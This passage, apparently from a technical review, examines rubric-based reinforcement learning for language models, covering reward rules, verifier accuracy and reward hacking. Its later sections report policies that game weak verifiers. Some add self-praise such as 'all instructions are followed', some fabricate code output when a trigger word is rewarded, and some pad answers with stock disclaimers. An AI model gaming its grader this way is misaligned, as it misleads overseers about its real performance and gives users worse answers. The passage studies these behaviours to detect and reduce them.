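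In a different project, Surge AI trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model to complete office tasks with software tools. Most tasks took at least 25 to 40 steps, and a Python script graded the outcome. With pass/fail reward, the model earned any reward in four attempts on only 16.8% of the training tasks. Rewarding the share of criteria met raised this to 82.7%. A smaller model earned a reward on only 2.4% of tasks under the pass/fail rule.

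These percentages overstate how many tasks could teach the model something. If all four attempts at a task meet the same three of ten criteria, the task counts towards the 82.7%, but there is no difference between the attempts for the model to learn from. Even so, the increase is large enough that partial credit almost certainly helped more tasks produce a signal. Surge doesn't report how a model trained on pass/fail reward performed, so we can't tell from these figures how much partial credit improved the final model. The figures also involve no verifier errors, since the graders were scripts.

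In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard directly measured the share of groups with different rewards. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, which the researchers turned into a rubric of four weighted criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The final reward combined the rubric score with a graded measure of the search results.

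| Reward | Groups of eight with a signal | Answer found in top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | | 71.9% |
| Pass/fail search result | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search result plus rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

Giving six times as many groups a signal only brought the trained model's search results back to the level of the unrewritten question. The rubric gave a signal to very few additional groups but improved the search results by about two points. More signal therefore helped only when the reward also measured something useful.

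The pass/fail reward in this study depended on whether the search succeeded, not on meeting every rubric criterion, so the study doesn't compare all-or-nothing and fractional rubric rewards. The software replaced groups without a signal only when the reward was graded, which gave the graded rewards an extra advantage in the last column.

Difficulty doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the missing signal. Bansal and colleagues found that all eight rewrites failed in 18.3% of groups. If that figure describes the same groups as the 6.5%, all eight succeeded in the remaining 75%. Pass/fail reward can't distinguish a good success from a barely adequate one, which would also become a problem for RIFL as the policy improved. With a rubric, fractional reward wouldn't help, because every response that meets all the criteria gets 1 under both rules.

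### Weights, overall ratings and comparisons

Gunjal and colleagues compared two forms of partial credit, a fixed weighted sum and an overall rating from the verifier, but did not test an all-or-nothing reward. They report that the overall rating gave the strongest results across their medical and scientific tests, and they describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but potentially brittle. The overall rating plausibly did better because the verifier can lower it sharply when a supposedly minor omission ruins a particular answer, while a fixed weight is the same for every answer. However, an overall rating leaves the developer with no record of which criteria failed.

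The weights may matter little. A policy trained on rubrics without category labels scored 38.8% on held-out HealthBench prompts, compared with 37.2% for one trained with the labels. This small difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to spend much effort choosing between weights of 0.7 and 0.9.

An overall rating still scores each response by itself. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead had a judge compare the responses in a group with each other. For each criterion, a response's reward was the share of the other responses that it beat. The researchers also introduced the criteria in stages. In their creative writing experiments, they added one every 100 training steps and gave half of the total weight to the newest one. They didn't compare all-or-nothing with fractional reward, but they tested the group comparisons and the staged criteria separately.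 The first column below shows the win rate against the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in creative writing, and the second shows the improvement on HealthBench.

| Reward | Creative writing | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scored individually, all criteria at once | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Compared in pairs, all criteria at once | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Scored individually, criteria in stages | 55.7% | +13.4% |
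| Compared in pairs, criteria in stages | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Comparing responses made a large difference in creative writing but very little in medicine. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the kind of criterion. A judge can decide fairly reliably whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, so seeing a second answer helps little. It is easier to judge whether a story has a clear plot by comparing it with another story. Instruction following is mostly closer to medicine. If two Ozarks responses both use plain bold headers, forcing the judge to prefer one would only add noise. Comparisons also take a lot of compute, since a group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs for every criterion.

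### Choosing a rule

All-or-nothing reward is a reasonable default when the rubrics are of moderate length, the user needs every instruction followed, and the policy already succeeds fairly often, as was the case in RIFL. For a small model with 20 or more criteria per prompt, all-or-nothing reward is a poor choice and fractional reward is the obvious starting point. A developer could also begin with fractional reward and switch to all-or-nothing once perfect responses become common, to avoid rewarding near misses indefinitely, but none of the experiments above tried this.

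Weights or gates make sense when one failure matters far more than another, as when a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose but is well formatted. An overall rating suits broad questions of quality for which nobody can justify a set of weights. Pairwise comparisons are probably worthwhile only for subjective criteria.

A developer can test part of this choice before training. Bansal and colleagues sampled eight rewrites per question from the untrained model and applied every reward to the same samples. With a rubric, the verifier would need to check each response only once, because the all-or-nothing, fractional and weighted rewards all use the same verdicts. If nearly every group of samples contains both successes and failures, there is little need for partial credit. If most groups contain only failures, all-or-nothing reward will waste most of the training run.

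## How accurate must the verifier be?

Nobody has established a minimum accuracy for a verifier used in training. A policy can learn from a quite inaccurate verifier if the errors are random. But if the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce, even a verifier that does well in tests may stop the policy from improving or make it worse. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

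### When errors are random

The simplest model treats each response as a success or a failure and assumes that the verifier's errors depend on nothing else. Let p be the share of responses that really succeed, t the share of successes that the verifier credits, and f the share of failures that it credits by mistake. The average reward is then

$$tp+f(1-p)=f+(t-f)\,p$$

Suppose t is 0.9 and f is 0.4. If the policy's success rate rises from 30% to 50%, the average reward also rises, but only half as much, from 0.55 to 0.65. Adding the constant f to every response's expected reward does no harm by itself, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

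The difference t − f is called Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that credits failures as often as successes, and negative for one that favours failures. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. On average, a success gets a higher advantage than a failure by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. In the example, with 30% of responses succeeding, the difference is about 1.0, compared with 2.2 for a perfect verifier. The success rate then changes according to

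$$\frac{dp}{ds}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where s is training time and η is the learning rate. Every other factor on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the success rate climbs towards 100%, however slowly. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative it gets steadily worse. A policy that never succeeds (p = 0) stays where it is, because it has no successes to reinforce.

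In this model, verifier errors affect how long training takes but not the final result. Near the end of training, cutting the remaining failures to a tenth takes about ten times as long if the verifier sometimes rejects successes, but only about three times as long if it never does.

The criterion-level scores for RIFL's verifier allow a rough estimate of J. The table assumes, as before, that 18% of criteria fail. The rows for whole rubrics also assume seven independent criteria and an all-or-nothing reward.

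| | Successes credited (t) | Failures credited (f) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single criteria, untrained Maverick | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Single criteria, trained verifier | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Whole rubrics, untrained Maverick | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Whole rubrics, trained verifier | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

By this estimate, training the verifier clearly improved J for single criteria but left it unchanged for whole rubrics, on which RIFL's default reward depends. Assuming a different failure rate barely changes this result. The trained verifier credits half as many failed responses but also rejects more successful ones, so it would be better only if false positives do more damage than false negatives. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since the published prompt-level scores suggest a larger improvement.

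### Training with deliberate errors

Researchers can test the theory by adding errors to a reliable reward. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and corrupted the unit test results. As predicted, the model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. Even when it improved, it did not catch up with a model trained on clean rewards in the time available. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

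*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that false positives did more harm than false negatives. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged its scores over six benchmarks and three random seeds. Adding 10% false negatives lowered the average from 48.4 to 47.8, and adding 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8. Both results favour RIFL's stricter verifier, although the differences are small.

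How errors are distributed also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, so each test acted like a rubric criterion. They flipped 10% of the results in four patterns, and in two other runs they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each one would pass. The table gives the best score on 90 validation problems, always graded by running the real tests.

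| Source of the training reward | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 |
| All results for a prompt flipped together | 0.891 |
| One test flipped for every response to a prompt | 0.893 |
| All tests flipped for individual responses | 0.864 |
| Individual results flipped | 0.854 |
| 30-billion-parameter model as verifier | 0.871 |
| 4-billion-parameter model as verifier | 0.704 |
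| No training | 0.487 |

Flipping every result for a prompt does little damage because it reverses all the advantages. If this happens 10% of the time, the wrong updates cancel some of the right ones and 80% of the signal remains on average. Errors in individual responses do more harm because they change which response in the group looks best. When Plesner and colleagues flipped whole groups at other rates, the loss was within one point up to 20% and about two points at 30%. The true losses could be larger, given the margins of error, and the researchers stress that they have not established a general threshold.

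Tolerance for verifier errors also varies between policies. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0 on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9 after clean training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped. J was 0.4 in that run, so the simple model would have predicted slower learning rather than collapse.

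The two runs with model verifiers are the most relevant to rubrics. With the 4-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's true score peaked early and fell to 0.652, while the verifier's reward kept rising. Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of the passes on their own policy's programs, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each result comes from a single run, and Plesner and colleagues caution that the comparison can't show which property of the verifier caused the difference. Unlike with the model verifiers, the researchers drew the artificial errors afresh each time, so the policy couldn't learn to cause them.

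### When the policy finds the errors

The simple model treats t and f as constants. If they were constant and known, a developer could make the reward right on average by subtracting f from it and dividing the result by t − f. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a correction that makes the reward right on average, and another that needs only the false-negative rate.

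In practice, f can rise during training. In the earlier example, t is 0.9 and the success rate is 30%. If the policy starts writing the kind of failed response that the verifier tends to credit, and f rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.69, even though the policy succeeds no more often than before. This increase is larger than the one from the real improvement to 50%, and someone looking only at the reward curve could not tell the two cases apart.

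*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that four earlier analyses, including those by Cai and colleagues and Rad and colleagues, treat errors as independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. They also cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. In the notation above, f rose from 0.32 to 0.83 with the same verifier.

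Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested patterned verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could introduce one kind of error at a time and still measure the model's true success rate. With an error-free verifier, the models' success rate rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but had little effect on the final result. But when the verifier wrongly rejected half of the correct answers, one of the two models finished lower, as Gupta and Joshi note.

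False positives that followed a pattern were much more harmful. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the correct one, f rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every response then received the full reward, so the policy had little to learn from and stopped improving. When the verifier credited any response that contained the word "Certainly", the policy's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python" as the trigger word, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

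The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A policy can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but to use "python", it learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause collapse, while one with a positive value tends to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappear before they do damage.

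The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, the researchers made the verifier stricter by having it accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but led to worse training, probably because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently. In another test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so it began by rejecting nearly all correct answers. This only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

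Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. For rubrics, the nearest equivalent would be to have experts or a much stronger model grade some of the training batches, which would be far more expensive than checking sums.

Models don't always learn to exploit a flawed verifier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites with naturally occurring gaps and found that false positives did not increase on average across three model families. But in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. A verifier can therefore be harmless on average and still reinforce bad behavior on some prompts.

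### A weak and a strong verifier

The most direct test with rubrics is Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they trained one copy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, with all other settings the same. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marked as met.

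Every 25 steps, the researchers had three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regrade the policy's responses to 300 test prompts in each field. These judges used the same rubrics, but their scores did not affect training, so a growing gap between their scores and the verifier's points to verifier errors.

To measure those errors, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. For each criterion, let N be 1 if the verifier credits it now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. Let U be 1 if all three judges reject it. With w as the criterion's weight in the rubric,

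$$\text{Exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum wNU}{\sum wN}$$

where the sums cover all criteria and all test prompts. If the verifier has newly credited 100 equally weighted criteria and the judges unanimously reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%. Requiring all three judges to agree makes this a cautious estimate. But the measure ignores criteria that lost credit over the same period, so it describes the quality of new credits and not the share of the total reward that is undeserved.

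With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, for most of the criteria the policy had apparently just learned to meet, all three judges said it did not meet them. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The policy still improved somewhat when trained with the weak verifier. In medicine, the judges' reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own reward did not show this decline and was highest at or near the end of training.

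The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies:

| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
| 100 | 0.2545 | 0.2660 |
| 200 | 0.2925 | 0.3029 |
| 300 | 0.2820 | 0.3173 |
| 350 | 0.2847 | 0.3190 |
| 450 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.2925 and then fell to 0.2773. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost 25% of its gain, but by their own figures it lost 19%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.3190 and stayed close to that. A developer who stopped the weak run at its peak would have achieved about three quarters of the strong run's best gain. Stopping early therefore helps, but it can't fully make up for a poor verifier.

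Using a more capable policy did not reduce exploitation. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies received higher rewards from the judges, but at all three sizes the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

These results come from only one trained policy per setting, so another random seed might have produced a smaller or larger difference. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a dataset of automatically generated rubrics, and a verifier's errors in applying expert-written criteria may be easier or harder for the policy to exploit. The experiment also used partial credit, so it doesn't show how the same verifiers would perform with RIFL's all-or-nothing reward.

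The reference judges are also models that make mistakes. On medical responses labelled by experts, their unanimous rejections had a macro F1 of 80.5%, barely above GPT-OSS-120B's 80.2%. Some of the strong verifier's apparent errors may therefore be the judges' errors, and any errors they share with it would go unnoticed. Judge error is less likely to explain the rise under GPT-4o-mini, because every run used the same judges, and HealthBench, with different prompts and a different grader, showed a similar decline.

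### Four points of macro F1

The two verifiers look much more alike in a conventional test of agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judgments with those of medical experts on 3,220 individual criteria, using responses written by GPT-4 models. The table shows the agreement scores alongside the results of the medical training runs.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 against medical experts | 76.3% | 80.2% |
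| Agreement with the three judges' majority | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Criteria credited against the majority | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Exploitation rate | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Final HealthBench score | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

A developer who saw only the first row could reasonably have chosen the cheaper verifier. A four-point difference is about as large as the criterion-level improvement that RIFL's training produced in Maverick. RIFL's scores come from different responses and criteria, so we can't use them to predict whether RIFL's verifier would behave more like GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B in Scale AI's experiment.

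A verifier's agreement on a fixed set of responses is a weak guide to how well it will work in training, because those responses weren't written to earn its reward. Suppose a verifier often credits a medical answer for recommending a treatment without giving the reason the criterion requires. If only 2% of the test responses omit the reason, the error hardly affects measured agreement. But in training, the policy can learn to omit the reason on every prompt where doing so earns the reward. A common but unpredictable error would lower agreement more but do less damage in training.

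The simple model does not predict this outcome either. According to the judges, the untrained policy met about a quarter of the medical criteria. That rate and the disagreements in the table give a J of roughly 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.8 for GPT-OSS-120B. Under the model, a J of 0.6 should slow learning somewhat without lowering final performance, but the policy peaked and then declined.

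Fixed tests are still useful for ruling out bad verifiers. Agreement with the judges separated the two models more clearly than agreement with experts did, perhaps because the experts' labels were less consistent. It also helped identify Qwen3-30B-A3B as a bad verifier, since that model credited 37.1% of the medical criteria against the judges' majority verdict. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the majority on 91.0% and 90.4% of medical criteria, but GPT-5-mini wrongly credited 7.7% of the criteria and GPT-OSS-20B only 5.0%. Since the evidence suggests that false positives do more harm, GPT-OSS-20B might be the safer choice despite its slightly lower agreement.

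### A signal for when to stop

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It compares how the policy responds to a prompt alone with how it responds when it is also given the rubric.

The researchers add the rubric to the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric and without it:

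$$\Delta=\text{average}\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}-\ell_{\text{rubric}}\big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 26% less probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the responses the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

Those rubric-guided responses are a good target. The untrained policy already received a medical reward of 0.75 from the three judges when given the rubric, compared with 0.25 without it. The rubric-guided reward stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the medical run with the weak verifier, so a worsening target does not explain why the gap closed.

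Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the judges' reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped closing or widened again midway through training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it kept narrowing. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the judges' highest reward. With the larger policies, it did so at the same step as the highest reward for the 14-billion-parameter model and 75 steps before it for the 32-billion-parameter model.

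The agreement about when to stop is better evidence than these strong correlations, because two measures that both rise early and then level off will be strongly correlated even if they have little to do with each other. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest lowered the judges' reward by at most 0.13%, while stopping at the training verifier's peak lowered it by between 0.45% and 1.81%. Using the gap to decide when to stop therefore gave a consistent but modest benefit.

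The results are the opposite of what we would expect if response length, another possible explanation, were responsible. Longer answers might contain more predictable text, but the gap stopped closing in the weak verifier's run even though medical responses became 4.1 times as long, compared with 2.8 times with the strong verifier.

The signal may be less informative for instruction following. A medical rubric contains facts that the question doesn't mention, so showing it to the policy makes a large difference. In the Ozarks example, the user has already asked for most of what the rubric requires, so the gap could be small even before training. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. A developer also can't tell from the gap which criteria the verifier gets wrong, and would still need to have some responses regraded.

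### What is known about RIFL's verifier

He and colleagues give only qualitative evidence that their trained verifier resists exploitation. They report that a policy trained with untrained Maverick as the verifier learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and that the fine-tuned verifier was more robust. In their example, the invitation to the dragon-themed party, the policy trained with the untrained verifier keeps rewriting the invitation while discussing its exclamation points, whereas the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier writes it once and stops.

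The second invitation is clearly better, but it contains ten exclamation points when the user asked for only five. One pair of responses can't show how often either verifier gives undeserved credit, or whether this becomes more common during training. He et al. leave measuring false positives at different stages of training to future work.

As one useful precaution, they scored the finished policy on AdvancedIF with o3-mini instead of the verifier used in training. The policy still improved, so it's unlikely that all of the training gain came from exploiting that verifier. Because the paper reports only the final result, we can't tell whether an earlier checkpoint would have scored higher.

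He and colleagues could make the missing measurement by asking experts to check 300 newly credited criteria from an early checkpoint and 300 from a late one, with each criterion from a different prompt. If the true error rate were around 40%, each estimate would have a standard error of about three percentage points, precise enough to detect a rise like the one in Scale AI's medical run. The check would be inexpensive, since the 600 labels would be less than 1% of the number the group probably collected to train the verifier.

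## What does the model learn to exploit?

A policy can earn undeserved reward in two ways. The verifier may misapply a criterion, for example by crediting the Ozarks headers even though they lack italics. Or the rubric may omit something that matters, such as whether the stated walking times are true. A more accurate verifier would catch the missing italics but not the false times.

### Responses that praise themselves

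In early experiments, He and colleagues noticed that the policy had begun adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. These sentences don't help the user, but could mislead the verifier into giving a high reward. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues note in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) that other researchers had already seen this behavior. In their example, a response describes its own advice as "the most relevant", and the verifier often scores the response as if this were true.

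The dragon-party invitation is a more elaborate case. Its first draft has 14 exclamation points, but the response gives the total as five and starts four rewrites, the last of which is unfinished. A verifier that counted the exclamation points would reject the first draft, but one that relied on the response's stated total might approve it.

He and colleagues responded by adding two generic criteria to every training prompt. One requires a response without artifacts such as "very verbose self-evaluation". The other requires a complete response whose last sentence isn't cut off. This probably helps because a policy that keeps revising its work eventually reaches the length limit.

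These criteria matter more under RIFL's all-or-nothing reward than they would under a fractional one. Under RIFL, a response gets 0 if the verifier notices the self-praise. With a fractional reward, these two criteria would bring a rubric of seven to nine, so a response that praised itself would lose only a ninth of the reward. If the self-praise also gained it two false credits, it would still score higher than it would have without the self-praise.

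The group says the two criteria fully solved the problem in its experiments, but it published only one pair of responses as evidence. Both respond to a request for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, with fruit or vegetables in about half of them. The policy trained with the criteria writes five jokes and stops, while the one trained without them follows each joke with a note on the requirements it meets, then revises one joke and keeps reprinting the set.

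The clean response is much easier to use, but it doesn't follow the instructions any better. All five of its jokes mention fruit or vegetables, as do four of the five in the other response's first set. He et al. don't report how often self-praise occurred with or without the added criteria, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

In Scale AI's experiments on medical and scientific questions, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier newly credited a criterion that all three judges rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the verifier and the judges, then wrote one sentence on how the verifier had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into categories. The example criteria and responses in the table are invented.

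| Verifier's mistake | Share | Criterion | What the response does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives each trail's length and elevation gain | Gives only the lengths |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | Warns that the trail is unsuitable for small children | Calls the trail steep and strenuous |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Tells hikers to check for ticks afterwards | Recommends insect repellent |

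The verifier's most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was to accept a response with only one of the two elements a criterion required. It did so despite an instruction in its prompt to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it, so splitting the criterion in two seems more promising than repeating the instruction.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also changed little during training and differed little between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as evidence of basic limitations in rubric verification rather than weaknesses of a particular model.

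That is plausible, but their method may exaggerate the similarity. They instructed GPT-5.4 to ignore the subject matter when describing each error, and the categories overlap. If a criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, a response without the reason could fall into either of the first two rows. The shares also depend on how many criteria of each kind the rubrics contain. If most criteria are compound, verifiers might handle them relatively well.

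These counts don't show which errors a policy finds first. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment built to study this. The researchers give the judge a known bias so they can see when the policy begins to exploit it, and they compare biases by how easy they are to discover and to exploit. Self-praise would presumably rank high on both, because it takes only one sentence and could work on any prompt, whereas a verifier's confusion about ticks and insect repellent would help on very few prompts.

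### When a correct score rewards a worse answer

Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the medical policy became worse in ways its rubrics barely measured. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier judges compare the final policy with the untrained model on 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The published counts, which exclude ties, cover 432 comparisons and give 86.3% and 82.2%. In 304 of these, the judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't.

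The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over the course of training, and the number of incorrect claims rose too.

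The judges' instructions explain some of the preference for the untrained model. They rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. An answer nearly three times as long will therefore tend to score lower even if the same share of its claims is true. Counting errors is sensible in medicine, because correct statements don't make up for a dangerous one. But other readers might care less about length than these judges did.

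An earlier Scale AI experiment with the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the opposite result. Rezaei and colleagues trained it on human-written rubrics for everyday requests, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wasn't given the rubrics, compare its responses with the untrained model's. The trained model won 62.2% of the comparisons. A response won only if the judge chose it in both presentation orders, so the untrained model won only 39.0% of comparisons against itself. This judge's instructions listed depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider. The subject and the source of the rubrics also differed, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

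A stronger verifier reduces the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. These figures come from a single judge, GPT-5.4, so they differ slightly from the table.

### Does rewarding content cause padding?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require accuracy or forbid something carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead or bore the reader.

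The policy improved on the content criteria, which carried most of the weight. The share of these that it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for accuracy and prohibitions fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can meet many of these with a stock sentence about consulting a doctor.

These changes happened together, but the results don't show that the balance of criteria caused them. The researchers compared each prompt's results with that prompt's average over eight checkpoints to remove the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts. The share of content criteria met had a correlation of 0.53 with response length, while the share of accuracy and prohibition criteria met had almost no correlation with it. But anything else that rose steadily during training would also correlate with length. Establishing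 the cause would require training a second policy on the same prompts with more weight on accuracy and brevity, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step.

They repeated the analysis on HealthBench prompts, where the judges' overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. They consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in the rating, because the policy did not train on them and the judges who gave the rating did not see them. A more likely explanation is that the responses grew less on these prompts, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

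Instruction-following rubrics may leave less room for padding because users often set limits on length. The Ozarks user asked for five to eight hikes and no more than three brief paragraphs on each.

### Adding the missing criteria

One remedy is to penalise bad behavior explicitly, but the evidence for doing so in advance is mixed. RIFL's two criteria removed the self-praise in the published example, whereas the pitfall criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics made no difference to the final score. The rubric's author also has to predict what the policy will do wrong.

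Rezaei and colleagues instead write new criteria as problems appear. At each training step, they sample eight responses to a prompt from the current policy and eight from a comparison model, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs that a response is gaming it. It turns these into weighted criteria, and a second pass merges duplicates, leaving about eight criteria. The verifier then scores the policy's responses on the original and new criteria together.

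The paper gives a simple argument for why this should help. Suppose the ideal reward is a weighted sum of criteria, of which the rubric lists only some. Let g_U be the gradient under the ideal reward, which is the direction in which training would change the policy's parameters, and let g_R be the gradient under the rubric. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

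where ‖w_I‖₁ is the total size of the weights on the missing criteria. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 3 and the researchers recover one with a weight of 1, the maximum error falls by a third. The actual error could fall by more or less than that. The argument also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the new criterion belongs in the ideal reward.

The researchers tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from human-written rubrics. For comparison, they trained another copy with the same general requirements added to every rubric. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a model judges responses to open-ended requests. AlpacaEval also has a version that adjusts for response length.

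| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| With criteria elicited from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| With criteria elicited by comparison with the untrained model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
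| With criteria elicited by comparison with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The human-written rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the length-adjusted rate did not improve. This suggests that most of the gain came from longer responses, so padding may be a problem with human-written criteria too.

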